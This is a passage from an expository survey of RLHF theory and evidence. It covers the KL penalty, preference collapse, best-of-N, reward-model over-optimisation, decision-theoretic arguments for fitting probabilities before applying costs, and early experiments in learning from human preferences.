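A probability of zero also stays zero, because multiplying it by any finite number gives zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the converse, that every response with some probability under the reference model keeps some under the best policy, and presents this as protection against collapse. The proof is correct, but the protection is weak in practice. In the bridge example, the vague answer's probability falls from 70% to 0.4% at β = 0.25. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so the practical limit is whether training ever samples the rare answer, which is a question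 of coverage.

### Preference collapse

A biased reference model can distort the policy even when every score is right. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse requests with no single correct answer, such as suggesting a drink. They want the model's answers to reflect how people's preferences are divided.

Suppose 60% of people prefer tea and 40% prefer coffee, a perfect reward model captures this, and the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time. At β = 1, the policy's odds are the product of the two sets of odds, so it suggests coffee 86% of the time. A β of about 0.16 would give the 60/40 split for this question, but other questions would need other values. Below that value, the policy exaggerates the majority's preference, and with no penalty it would suggest only tea. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference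 collapse for the extreme case in which the policy disregards a minority's preference almost entirely. They show that the bias remains if developers replace the KL divergence with another from the same broad family.

The policy would match people's preferences if the reward also corrected for the reference model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs such a reward for a simple distribution with two clusters. The reward is raised for outputs that the reference model gives too rarely and lowered for those it gives too often, so the best policy recovers the target distribution exactly. In the tea example, at β = 1, tea's score would need to be 2.6 higher than coffee's. The comparisons make it only 0.41 higher, because labellers judge the answers they are shown and don't know how often the model gives each one.

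Xiao and colleagues instead propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with −log π(y|x). This term rewards variety without reference to any other model. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), which gives the 60–40 split in the example. They prove that no other penalty produces this result, apart from variations that don't affect the optimum.

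But the reference model also keeps the text readable. There are far more meaningless strings of tokens than meaningful ones, and a reward model trained on ordinary responses may not score the meaningless ones sensibly. When Xiao and colleagues applied their method directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, the resulting model's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step, and a high value usually means unnatural text. They therefore applied the new penalty only to responses above a certain probability under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest, so the corrected method still relies on the reference model to identify normal text.

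With this version, the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, measured on pairs of responses, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. At β = 0.1, the improvement for Llama was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. The method also had side effects at β = 1, where the Llama model's average response grew from 108 tokens to 254 and its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6.

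It is harder to tell how often standard RLHF suppresses minority opinions. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and found that the reference model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of the two. They suspect length is the reason, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. Two long replies that both recommend tea could differ just as much in probability, so when one response is far more probable than another, the opinion it expresses isn't necessarily far more probable too.

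### What the penalty allows a policy to drop

Trained policies can also lose variety that π* would keep. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy often generates responses that are rare under the reference model, but small when the policy only stops generating some of the common ones.

Suppose the reference model explains a proof by algebra half the time and by a diagram half the time, and both explanations score equally well. The best policy keeps both. A policy that used only algebra would have a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, so at β = 0.05 bringing the diagrams back would improve the objective by only 0.035. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes some of the lost performance in reinforcement learning to this weak penalty, because the policy discards valid ways of reasoning that would have helped on other problems. Measuring the divergence in the other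 direction, averaged over the reference model's responses, shows when the policy has dropped some of them.

A small β makes this worse when the network can't represent π* exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that are 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. For example, training might be able to reach two policies. One is valid 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1, while the other is valid 99% of the time but has collapsed onto a few answers and has a KL divergence of 5. The collapsed policy has the higher objective whenever β is below 0.01, even if π* itself is both valid and varied.

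*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the average-reward term. The KL penalty can counteract this term, but only if developers tune it carefully. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that common outcomes receive less reward. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near the reference model.

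### Choosing among samples instead of training

Developers can also apply a score without changing any weights. In best-of-N, the model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Every answer therefore takes N times as much compute to generate. Policy optimisation instead uses a lot of compute once, during training, after which a single sample per prompt is enough.

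Best-of-N produces a different policy from π* because it uses only the ranking of the scores, so an answer that scores higher than the rest by 0.1 benefits as much as one that scores higher by 100. It also can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was before. Both properties help in the bridge example if the source is invented. With N = 16, it returns the plain answer with the year 98% of the time and the invented source less than 2% of the time, which is better than any value of β achieves. But with N = 1,000, the invented source appears 63% of the time. If the source were real, the N-fold limit would be a drawback, since matching the policy at β = 0.25 would take about 2,360 samples per question.

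When no two responses tie, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the original model is log N − (N − 1)/N. It grows slowly, from 1.8 at N = 16 to 5.9 at N = 1,000, even as the number of samples becomes impractical. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. They concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise. At equal reward-model scores, the two methods' results were much more alike, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a slightly higher peak in true quality.

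### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far developers can optimise a model against a reward model before true quality suffers. This would have taken a huge number of human judgments, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

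The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score continued to climb. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. For best-of-N, the peak comes at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at N up to 60,000.

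Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy was no more prone to over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

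Random errors in the scores can't fully explain the fall in quality. If each score were the true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for high scores would partly select for positive errors, so quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

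These experiments used GPT-3-era models, and the gold model imitated human judgment, so they leave out cases where raters prefer something that isn't better. The pattern also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

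### How much optimisation can the comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Under their rule, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed.

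They derive this from a simplified model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log N), and choosing it uses a KL divergence of about log N, so the improvement grows with √K. The comparisons impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and nothing in the data distinguishes the rest from one another. The improvement therefore can't exceed

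σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

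To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons it had labeled. They then drew 8,192 responses from a fixed model for each of 128 new prompts and found the value of N at which the average gold score peaked. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, versus 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels, and when they reweighted the responses by exp(r/β) instead of taking the best.

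The experiment clearly shows that returns to more comparisons diminish quickly. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest model, and the difference was statistically clear only for the larger ones. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy, and they located each peak using the gold score, which developers don't have.

Their theory also suggests why optimising too hard against a real reward model can do avoidable harm. An ideal reward model would score every response at its expected quality given the data, so responses unlike those in the comparisons would get average scores. Optimising too hard against it would bring no further benefit but would do no harm. Real reward models sometimes give unfamiliar responses very high scores, and strong optimisation pushes the policy towards those responses.

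### Why the KL penalty isn't a cure

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, a penalised policy scored higher on the reward model than an unpenalised one, but its gold score was not measurably better. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, but it fits the log-odds rule, in which a larger β weakens both correct and incorrect scores. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

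Whether the KL penalty works depends on how rare the reward model's very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if these errors are rare enough (light-tailed), relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If they are less rare (heavy-tailed), some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the base model. For example, a base model might give certain worthless responses once in a million times, and the reward model might wrongly score them at 1,000. A policy that gives those responses 1% of the time raises its average score by 10, but its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.08.

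The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, which makes that particular failure less of a concern. They warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, as real-world data often is. Light tails also don't rule out the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, because the proof by Kwa and colleagues assumes that the errors follow a fixed pattern and that training finds the best policy.

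Other remedies change the score itself. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining several reward models, or lowering the scores of uncertain responses, reduced over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues estimate the gain from retraining the reward model on new comparisons as the policy changes. Covering the same distance d in k rounds would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k. The estimate, which they didn't test, assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

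## Is it better in principle to fit a model first and bring in preferences afterwards?

Best-of-N uses preferences only to choose among a model's responses, whereas RLHF uses them to train the model. Statisticians, economists and operations researchers have compared these two designs for decades, mostly on simpler problems than writing text, such as deciding whether to scan a patient or how much stock to order.

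### Probabilities first, costs later

Suppose a clinic has to decide which patients to scan. Scanning a healthy patient, a false alarm, costs 1, and failing to scan a sick one, a miss, costs 9. For a patient who is sick with probability q, scanning has an expected cost of 1 − q and not scanning has an expected cost of 9q. The two are equal when q is 0.1, so the clinic should scan everyone above that threshold. For other costs, the threshold is

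τ = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN is the cost of a miss.

Now suppose half the patients have a probability of 0.05 and the other half 0.30. The clinic scans only the 0.30 group. The patients it doesn't scan cost 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 each on average, and those it scans cost 0.70, so the overall average is 0.575. If the costs change, the clinic needs a new threshold but not a new model. It would scan everyone if a miss cost 99, and nobody if a miss cost 1. The main argument from decision theory for fitting a model first is that people can apply any costs to correct probabilities, including costs nobody thought of during training.

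A cruder model might give every patient the average probability, 0.175. It would still be calibrated, since 17.5% of the patients are sick. But the clinic would then scan everyone, at an average cost of 0.825, and no threshold could separate the two groups. If a miss cost 4, the threshold would be 0.2 and the clinic would scan nobody, at an average cost of 0.70 instead of 0.45 with the finer model. Useful probabilities therefore have to distinguish between cases as well as match the overall frequency.

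The logarithmic loss used in pretraining is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probability equals the true one. If an event has a probability of 0.3, predicting 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 and 0.76 for predicting 0.1. Training with this loss doesn't require anyone to decide which mistakes are worse.

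The clinic could instead build its costs into training by counting the loss on each sick patient nine times. The best prediction for a patient with probability q of being sick is then 9q / (9q + 1 − q), which turns 0.05 into 0.32, 0.10 into 0.50 and 0.30 into 0.79. With a cutoff of 0.5, the clinic makes the same decisions as before. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) starts from this equivalence. If the model learns perfectly, the costs can enter during training or afterwards with the same result, so any advantage must come from what an imperfect model learns under each loss.

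### Learning only what the decision needs

The clinic only needs to know whether a patient's probability is above 0.1. A model that also learns to tell 0.3 from 0.9 uses data and capacity on a distinction the clinic doesn't need. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, therefore recommended learning a classification directly. Ng and Jordan (2001) quote his advice to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step" in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* and test it by comparing two simple methods.

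Naive Bayes is a generative method. To filter spam, it learns how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, treats the words as independent of one another, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a new message is spam. Logistic regression is discriminative, meaning that it learns directly how much each word should count towards the decision, without modelling how people write messages. Both methods add up a number for each word and compare the total with a threshold, so they differ only in how they choose the numbers.

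With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it finds the best weights for the decision, while naive Bayes assumes that words are independent, which may cause errors. But Ng and Jordan prove that naive Bayes can get close to its own limit with far fewer examples. The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of features for naive Bayes, and in proportion to the number of features for logistic regression. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies the requirement by 1,000 for logistic regression and by only 2 for naive Bayes. Naive Bayes requires fewer examples because it estimates each frequency separately, by counting, and a fairly small sample is enough to get all the frequencies roughly right. The proof requires that neither class is very rare, that a good share of the features carry information about the class,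 and that the features aren't too strongly correlated within a class.

So naive Bayes may do better with few examples and logistic regression with many, and Ng and Jordan report that repeated experiments on 15 public datasets supported this. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) still concludes that, in practice, naive Bayes should do better only with small samples. In *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, Xue and Titterington use further experiments and simulations to question how reliable the pattern is.

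In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the proof to more than two classes and to the usual loss for logistic regression. They also trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on features from frozen pretrained vision models. Naive Bayes approached its limit faster in every setting and showed promise when there were few labelled images. They saw the switch from naive Bayes to logistic regression as the better method in models pretrained on labelled images, which suggests that the best choice for a later stage depends partly on the kind of pretraining.

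These comparisons give both methods the same labelled examples, but a language model's first stage uses a separate and far larger supply of unlabelled text, so they can't show whether pretraining is worthwhile. They do show why Vapnik's advice isn't a general rule, since a method that solves the harder problem can still reach a good decision with fewer labelled examples.

### What an average leaves out

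Operations researchers discuss a similar choice under the name "predict-then-optimise". A company predicts unknown quantities, such as travel times, and then finds the best decision as if the predictions were exact. In end-to-end training, it instead adjusts the predictor to improve the resulting decisions. The usual argument for end-to-end training is that every model makes errors, so it should make them where they do least harm. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) shows that end-to-end training can produce better decisions even when each method makes the best possible predictions for its own loss.

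Suppose a delivery company is choosing between two depots and wants to minimise travel time multiplied by the number of orders. On dry days, which are half of all days, trips from the city depot take 10 minutes and there are 10 orders. On wet days, they take 30 minutes and there are 30 orders. Trips from the motorway depot always take 22 minutes. Trips from the city depot average 20 minutes and there are 20 orders on average, so multiplying the averages gives 400 for the city depot and 440 for the motorway depot. But the city depot's actual figure is 100 on dry days and 900 on wet days, which averages 500, more than the motorway depot's 440. If the company uses only the averages, it chooses the wrong depot even though the averages are correct, because they leave out the fact that trips from the city are slow when there are many orders.

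End-to-end training could solve this by learning to predict 25 minutes for the city depot. Multiplied by 20 orders, that gives the correct cost, even though it isn't the average travel time. Cameron and colleagues prove that when a cost multiplies two predicted quantities, the gap between the methods can grow without limit as the problem gets larger. Predicting averages first is optimal if the cost is linear in those quantities, or if the two quantities are independent given the model's inputs, so the company in the example would avoid the mistake by giving its models the weather forecast.

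Cameron and colleagues also simulated a company choosing one of 20 sites to serve 20 customers, with a hidden factor linking demand to travel time at half the sites. End-to-end training did as well as directly estimating the average product of demand and travel time, whatever the correlation between them. Predicting the two averages separately and multiplying them did equally well when there was no correlation, but increasingly badly as positive correlation grew. With negative correlation, this method overestimated the product at the affected sites but still tended to choose the right site, so the errors often did no harm. The researchers found published systems for buses, ride-sharing and supply chains that multiply separate predictions in this way, but no raw data to measure the loss in practice.

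The mistake in the depot example comes from reducing the forecast to averages. A model that gave equal chances to "10 minutes and 10 orders" and "30 minutes and 30 orders" would also lead to the right depot, and it would remain useful if the company changed its objective. Cameron and colleagues prove that in some problems end-to-end training does worse than optimising over the full distribution, because it still passes a single set of predictions to the optimiser. Their result counts less against pretraining, because a language model predicts each token from those before it and can represent which outcomes occur together. Reward models are closer to the depot example, because they give a single score to a response that some people like and others dislike.

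Predicting first has another weakness when the decision affects the outcome. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) discusses shops that set prices using a model of demand. Suppose a shop sold 100 items a day at £8 and 80 at £12. A straight line through these points implies that revenue is highest at £14, a price the shop has never offered. The optimiser has chosen a price where the model has the least data to support it, as a policy does when it finds responses unlike those in the comparisons.

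Cristian and colleagues train the demand model so that the revenue it implies at past prices matches the revenue earned. In a more cautious version, they consider every model that fits the data well and choose the price with the highest worst-case revenue across those models. In their pricing and assortment experiments, both versions did significantly better than predicting first. Unlike the company choosing a depot, the shop can't check every alternative against its records, because it doesn't know what would have happened at prices it never charged.

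### When the model has the wrong shape

A forecast of the full distribution can also mislead if the model can't represent the true distribution. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing a model's parameters. Fitting first uses maximum likelihood, then finds the best decision for the fitted distribution. Integrated training chooses the parameters whose decisions would have performed best on the data.

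One of their examples is a seller deciding how much to stock. Suppose a bakery's daily demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 loaves. Each unsold loaf costs 1 and each loaf it runs short costs 9, so the best order is large enough on 90% of days. That is 140 loaves, with an average cost of 45. But the baker models demand with an exponential distribution, in which low demand is most common and a few days have very high demand. Its only parameter is the mean, which maximum likelihood sets to 100, the true mean. The best order under the model is then 230 loaves, with an average cost of 130. Integrated training sets the mean to about 61, which describes demand poorly but leads to the best order.

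The adjusted parameter suits only those costs. If an unsold loaf and a missing one each cost 1 instead, the best order is 100 loaves, with an average cost of 25. The model fitted by maximum likelihood leads to an order of 69 loaves, with an average cost of 34. The integrated model, whose parameter was adjusted for the old costs, leads to an order of 42, with an average cost of 58.

If demand really followed an exponential distribution, fitting first would also be better for the original costs. Maximum likelihood uses the sales from every day, while integrated training depends on where the busiest tenth of days begins. With a large sample, integrated training would need about 1.7 times as many days of data to set the order as precisely.

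A 2023 paper by Elmachtoub and colleagues compared the methods as the amount of data grows without limit. Integrated training did better unless the model was exactly right, in which case fitting first did better. Since no model is exactly right, this seemed to favour integrated training almost everywhere. The 2025 paper instead looks at finite samples and measures regret, which is how much worse a decision turns out than the best one. It finds that integrated training is less likely to produce large regret when the model is badly wrong, but that fitting first can be less likely to do so when the model is nearly right. In some cases between these, integrated training usually has lower regret, but fitting first protects better against the very worst results.

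A large language model can represent far more distributions than the baker's model can, which is a reason to fit it first. But these theorems concern models with a fixed set of parameters and independent data, and nobody knows how to check whether a language model is "nearly right" in their sense.

### Can embedding preferences make a model learn less?

Gans argues that embedding can do harm even when the costs never change. He treats training as a choice of how finely to distinguish between cases. Finer distinctions lower the training loss, but they also use up data, computation and model capacity. If Q is the probability that the model gives to a randomly chosen case, training minimises

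E[H(Q)] + C(Q)

where H(q) is the lowest expected loss for a case with probability q, and C is the cost of learning to distinguish the cases.

In the clinic, the ordinary logarithmic loss averages 0.464 if the model gives everyone a 0.175 probability of being sick, and 0.405 if it separates the two groups, a gain of 0.059. If the clinic builds its own costs into training by giving sick patients a weight of 1 and healthy ones a weight of 1/9, the gain falls to 0.027. Suppose a model learns the distinction only when the gain exceeds 0.04. The ordinary model then learns it and the weighted model doesn't, so the clinic's average cost per patient is 0.825 with the weighted model and 0.575 with the ordinary one.

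Gans's contraction theorem generalises this. It assumes that training behaves like the minimisation above, that embedding preferences reduces the gain from finer distinctions, and that one of the two resulting models is at least as informative as the other. Under these assumptions, the embedded model's probabilities have the same average as the ordinary model's but are less spread out. The proof adds two inequalities, which state that each model does at least as well on its own objective as the other model does. The learning costs cancel, and the sum shows that the embedded model cannot be the more informative one.

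The separation theorem follows. For a patient with probability q, the clinic's lowest possible cost is the smaller of 9q and 1 − q. Merging patients before deciding can therefore never lower the average cost. The same holds for any other costs, so an ordinary model with preferences applied afterwards is at least as good for every decision about the same outcome. Gans also uses this reasoning to compare proper scoring rules. Under the same assumptions, the logarithmic loss leads to more informative models than the squared error between the probability and the outcome, provided that developers don't rescale either loss.

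The answer depends heavily on the assumed scale of the weights. Weights of 9 and 1 express the same trade-off as 1 and 1/9, but they raise the gain from separating the groups to 0.24, so the weighted model would learn the distinction more easily than the ordinary one. Multiplying the whole loss by nine has the same effect as making learning nine times easier. Gans acknowledges that his condition holds for the weighted logarithmic loss only if neither weight is above 1, and that common ways of setting the weights violate this limit.

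The assumption that one model is at least as informative as the other also excludes the case that best fits Vapnik's advice. A model trained on the clinic's costs might distinguish patients better around 0.1 and worse around 0.8, while an ordinary model does the reverse. Neither model is then more informative overall, and the one trained on the clinic's costs may well be better for the clinic. Gans thinks the assumption is reasonable when a single factor, such as training time or model size, limits learning. He cites a 2025 paper by Autor and colleagues as evidence that heavy reweighting can reduce what a model learns. He also proposes testing for contraction by comparing the spread of calibrated predictions, but he doesn't run the test.

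### When people can't use the probabilities

The separation theorem also assumes that somebody applies the right threshold at no cost. Gans cites a 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues that casts doubt on this. The radiologists knew that an AI system's probabilities were well calibrated, but many overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgments. Radiologists and the AI did so badly together that the researchers recommended giving many cases to one or the other alone.

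Gans therefore accounts for the effort of reading and interpreting a probability, which rises with the amount of information in it. Embedding preferences is better when the effort it saves is worth more than the losses from worse decisions. In the clinic, the detailed model saves 0.25 per patient compared with an output of 0.175 for everyone. If the effort of using the detailed model's output were worth more than 0.25 per patient, the staff would do better to ignore it and scan everyone.

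This reversal requires that users can't effortlessly simplify the output themselves. If they could, the more informative model would never be worse. A developer can often get the same result by keeping an ordinary model and showing users a recommendation or a few risk categories instead of a number. Radiologists' difficulty with probabilities is therefore a stronger reason to automate the last step than to change how the model learns.

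### RLHF embeds preferences in the generator

A system can be trained in two stages without keeping preferences separate from the generator. In both RLHF and DPO, the second stage changes the generator's probabilities. With best-of-N on a base model that has had no preference tuning, developers can change how outputs are scored without changing the generator. When best-of-N is used on a tuned assistant, some preferences are already built into the generator, and only those in the scoring remain separate.

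Suppose a base model answers a question in detail half the time and briefly half the time. One user values the detailed answer at 0.84 and the brief one at 0.44, while another values them at 0.36 and 0.86. Tuning the model on the first user's scores with β = 0.1 makes the detailed answer about 55 times as likely as the brief one. The average values are as follows, with each user's own scores determining the best of five answers.

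| System | User who wants detail | User who wants brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, one sample | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Tuned model, one sample | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Base model, best of five | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Tuned model, best of five | 0.84 | 0.40 |

For the user who wants detail, one sample from the tuned model is as good as the best of five from the base model. Tuning makes the model worse for the user who wants brevity, and choosing among five of its samples hardly helps because the brief answer has become rare. Gans proves that if the goal is fixed and the reward measures it accurately, RLHF does at least as well as sampling once from the base model. He also proves that if goals vary and the best response varies with them, then for a small enough β the tuned policy does worse on average than a system that always picks the best response for the current goal. He calls this loss a "capability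 tax".

That ideal system can choose from every response the base model might write, whereas real best-of-N chooses from only N. If a service can draw only one or two samples, embedding may be better even when goals vary. Users can also state their goals in the prompt. A request for "a few sentences" can make the brief answer score higher, and the tuned policy can learn to follow such requests. The loss is therefore most likely for goals stated in neither the prompt nor the raters' instructions. A larger β reduces the loss, but it also reduces the gain on the goal that developers trained for.

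### From scalar predictions to text

The separation theorem applies directly to the classifier that many assistants use to estimate the probability that a response is acceptable. Suppose showing an acceptable response has a utility of 1, showing an unacceptable one has a utility of −9, and generating another has a utility of −0.5. The system should show a response if its estimated probability is above 0.85. If the developer later lowers the utility of showing an unacceptable response to −19, the threshold rises to 0.925, but the classifier doesn't need retraining. An ordinary reward model can't replace this classifier by itself, because its scores aren't comparable from one prompt to the next, so no single threshold works.

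Gans says that his main theorems don't cover text generation. They concern a single probability, such as the probability that a patient is sick. He extends them to outcomes with many possible values, but the assumption that one model is more informative than another is much harder to satisfy there, and he considers it implausible for models of whole texts. His results about RLHF use different mathematics, because RLHF is meant to raise the average quality of the output, while the contraction theorem compares predictions that have the same average.

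The two kinds of model also differ in what they predict. The clinic's model predicts illness, which the clinic's costs depend on. A base model predicts text, not whether the text is true, safe or useful, so no threshold on its probabilities would identify the responses people want. The second stage therefore has to do more than apply known costs to finished predictions.

The arguments for end-to-end training depend on a similar assumption. Cameron, Elmachtoub and their colleagues assume a known cost function, so the company or the baker can calculate what any decision would have cost on past data. Developers of assistants must estimate the equivalent function from comparisons. If they train a generator directly on that estimate, the generator learns its errors along with the preferences. If they use the estimate only to choose among samples, its errors still affect which response users see,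 but developers can correct it without retraining the generator.

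## What is gained by pretraining before asking for feedback?

Human comparisons can train a policy that has had no pretraining. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this with simulated robots and Atari games, starting from neural networks with random weights. Two years later, researchers at OpenAI applied much the same method to a pretrained language model.

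### Learning from comparisons alone

An untrained policy moves more or less at random. Christiano and colleagues cut its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and showed people two clips at a time. People picked the clip in which better things happened, called the pair a tie, or skipped it if they couldn't tell. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, taking a clip's score to be the sum of the scores at each moment in it. They allowed for a 10% chance that a person had answered at random, since people make slips even when one clip is much better. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to raise the predicted score. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept comparing newer behaviour as the policy improved.

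On eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and balancing a pole, 700 comparisons per task were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning, which has access to the true reward. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to describe with a formula, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each, or about five hours of a person's time. The researchers also simulated a rater who always preferred the clip with more points. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 of these simulated comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the game score. In Seaquest and Qbert, they took longer to reach that level, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it.

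Feedback from real people usually worked about as well as feedback from the simulated rater, or slightly worse. With human feedback, the Qbert policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in Enduro, a driving game, human feedback worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning. An untrained policy driving at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each of the human results comes from a single training run.

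These policies did have a large source of information besides people, which was the game itself. Each Atari run included 50 million time steps of play, and people judged less than 1% of the policy's experience. The game also turns any sequence of button presses into valid play, so even a random player produces some clips that are better than others.

### Why random text gives people nothing to compare

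Without pretraining, a language model starts by writing random tokens. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If 100 of them would make sense at each step, only about one random 24-token passage in 10⁶⁵ would make sense throughout. A person shown two strings of gibberish can still pick one, but the choice gives almost no information about what makes a good summary or a kind reply. A reward model trained on such choices couldn't guide the policy towards sentences, because its training data would contain none.

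This problem is milder in games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) explains that random exploration reaches too few situations, so people compare clips that are too similar for their choices to convey much. In its method, the policy first imitates expert players, then improves on them using comparisons.

Direct human feedback was also rare in language systems before large pretrained models. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 papers from 2014 to 2019 and found that few had asked people to judge outputs, and most of those were in information retrieval. Human feedback was expensive, so researchers often simulated it, for instance by measuring how closely a translation matched an existing human one.

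Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started both the policy and the reward model from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one set of tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a happier or more vividly descriptive style, and labellers picked the best of four continuations. After 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the tuned model to the original for 88% of passages in the happiness task and 86% in the description task. Collecting 10,000 or 20,000 choices made little difference, but fewer than 5,000 gave worse results.

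Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the labellers didn't have to teach the model grammar or how to follow a story. In their 5,000 choices, they only had to judge style, by picking whichever of several readable continuations was happier or more descriptive. GPT-2 may also already have represented something like happiness, since earlier research had found that generative models could learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples.

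Summarising took far more feedback and worked less well. After the model was tuned on 60,000 choices, labellers preferred its summaries to the original model's for 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles. They even preferred them to summaries written by people. But the tuned model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers seem to have used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries to be accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model in each case. Still, labellers slightly preferred the summaries of a program that copied the first three sentences of the source to those of the tuned model.

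### What the label counts can't show

The numbers of labels in these experiments don't measure how much pretraining helps. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 choices for summaries, about 11 times the 5,500 that Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game, but the tasks differ in difficulty, and success was measured by labellers' approval for the summaries and by points for the game. The labels also differ, because a choice among four options can carry up to two bits of information, twice as much as a choice between two. People also disagree a lot about text. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way choices. They agreed with their contractors on 38% of choices for happiness and 46% for Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25%.

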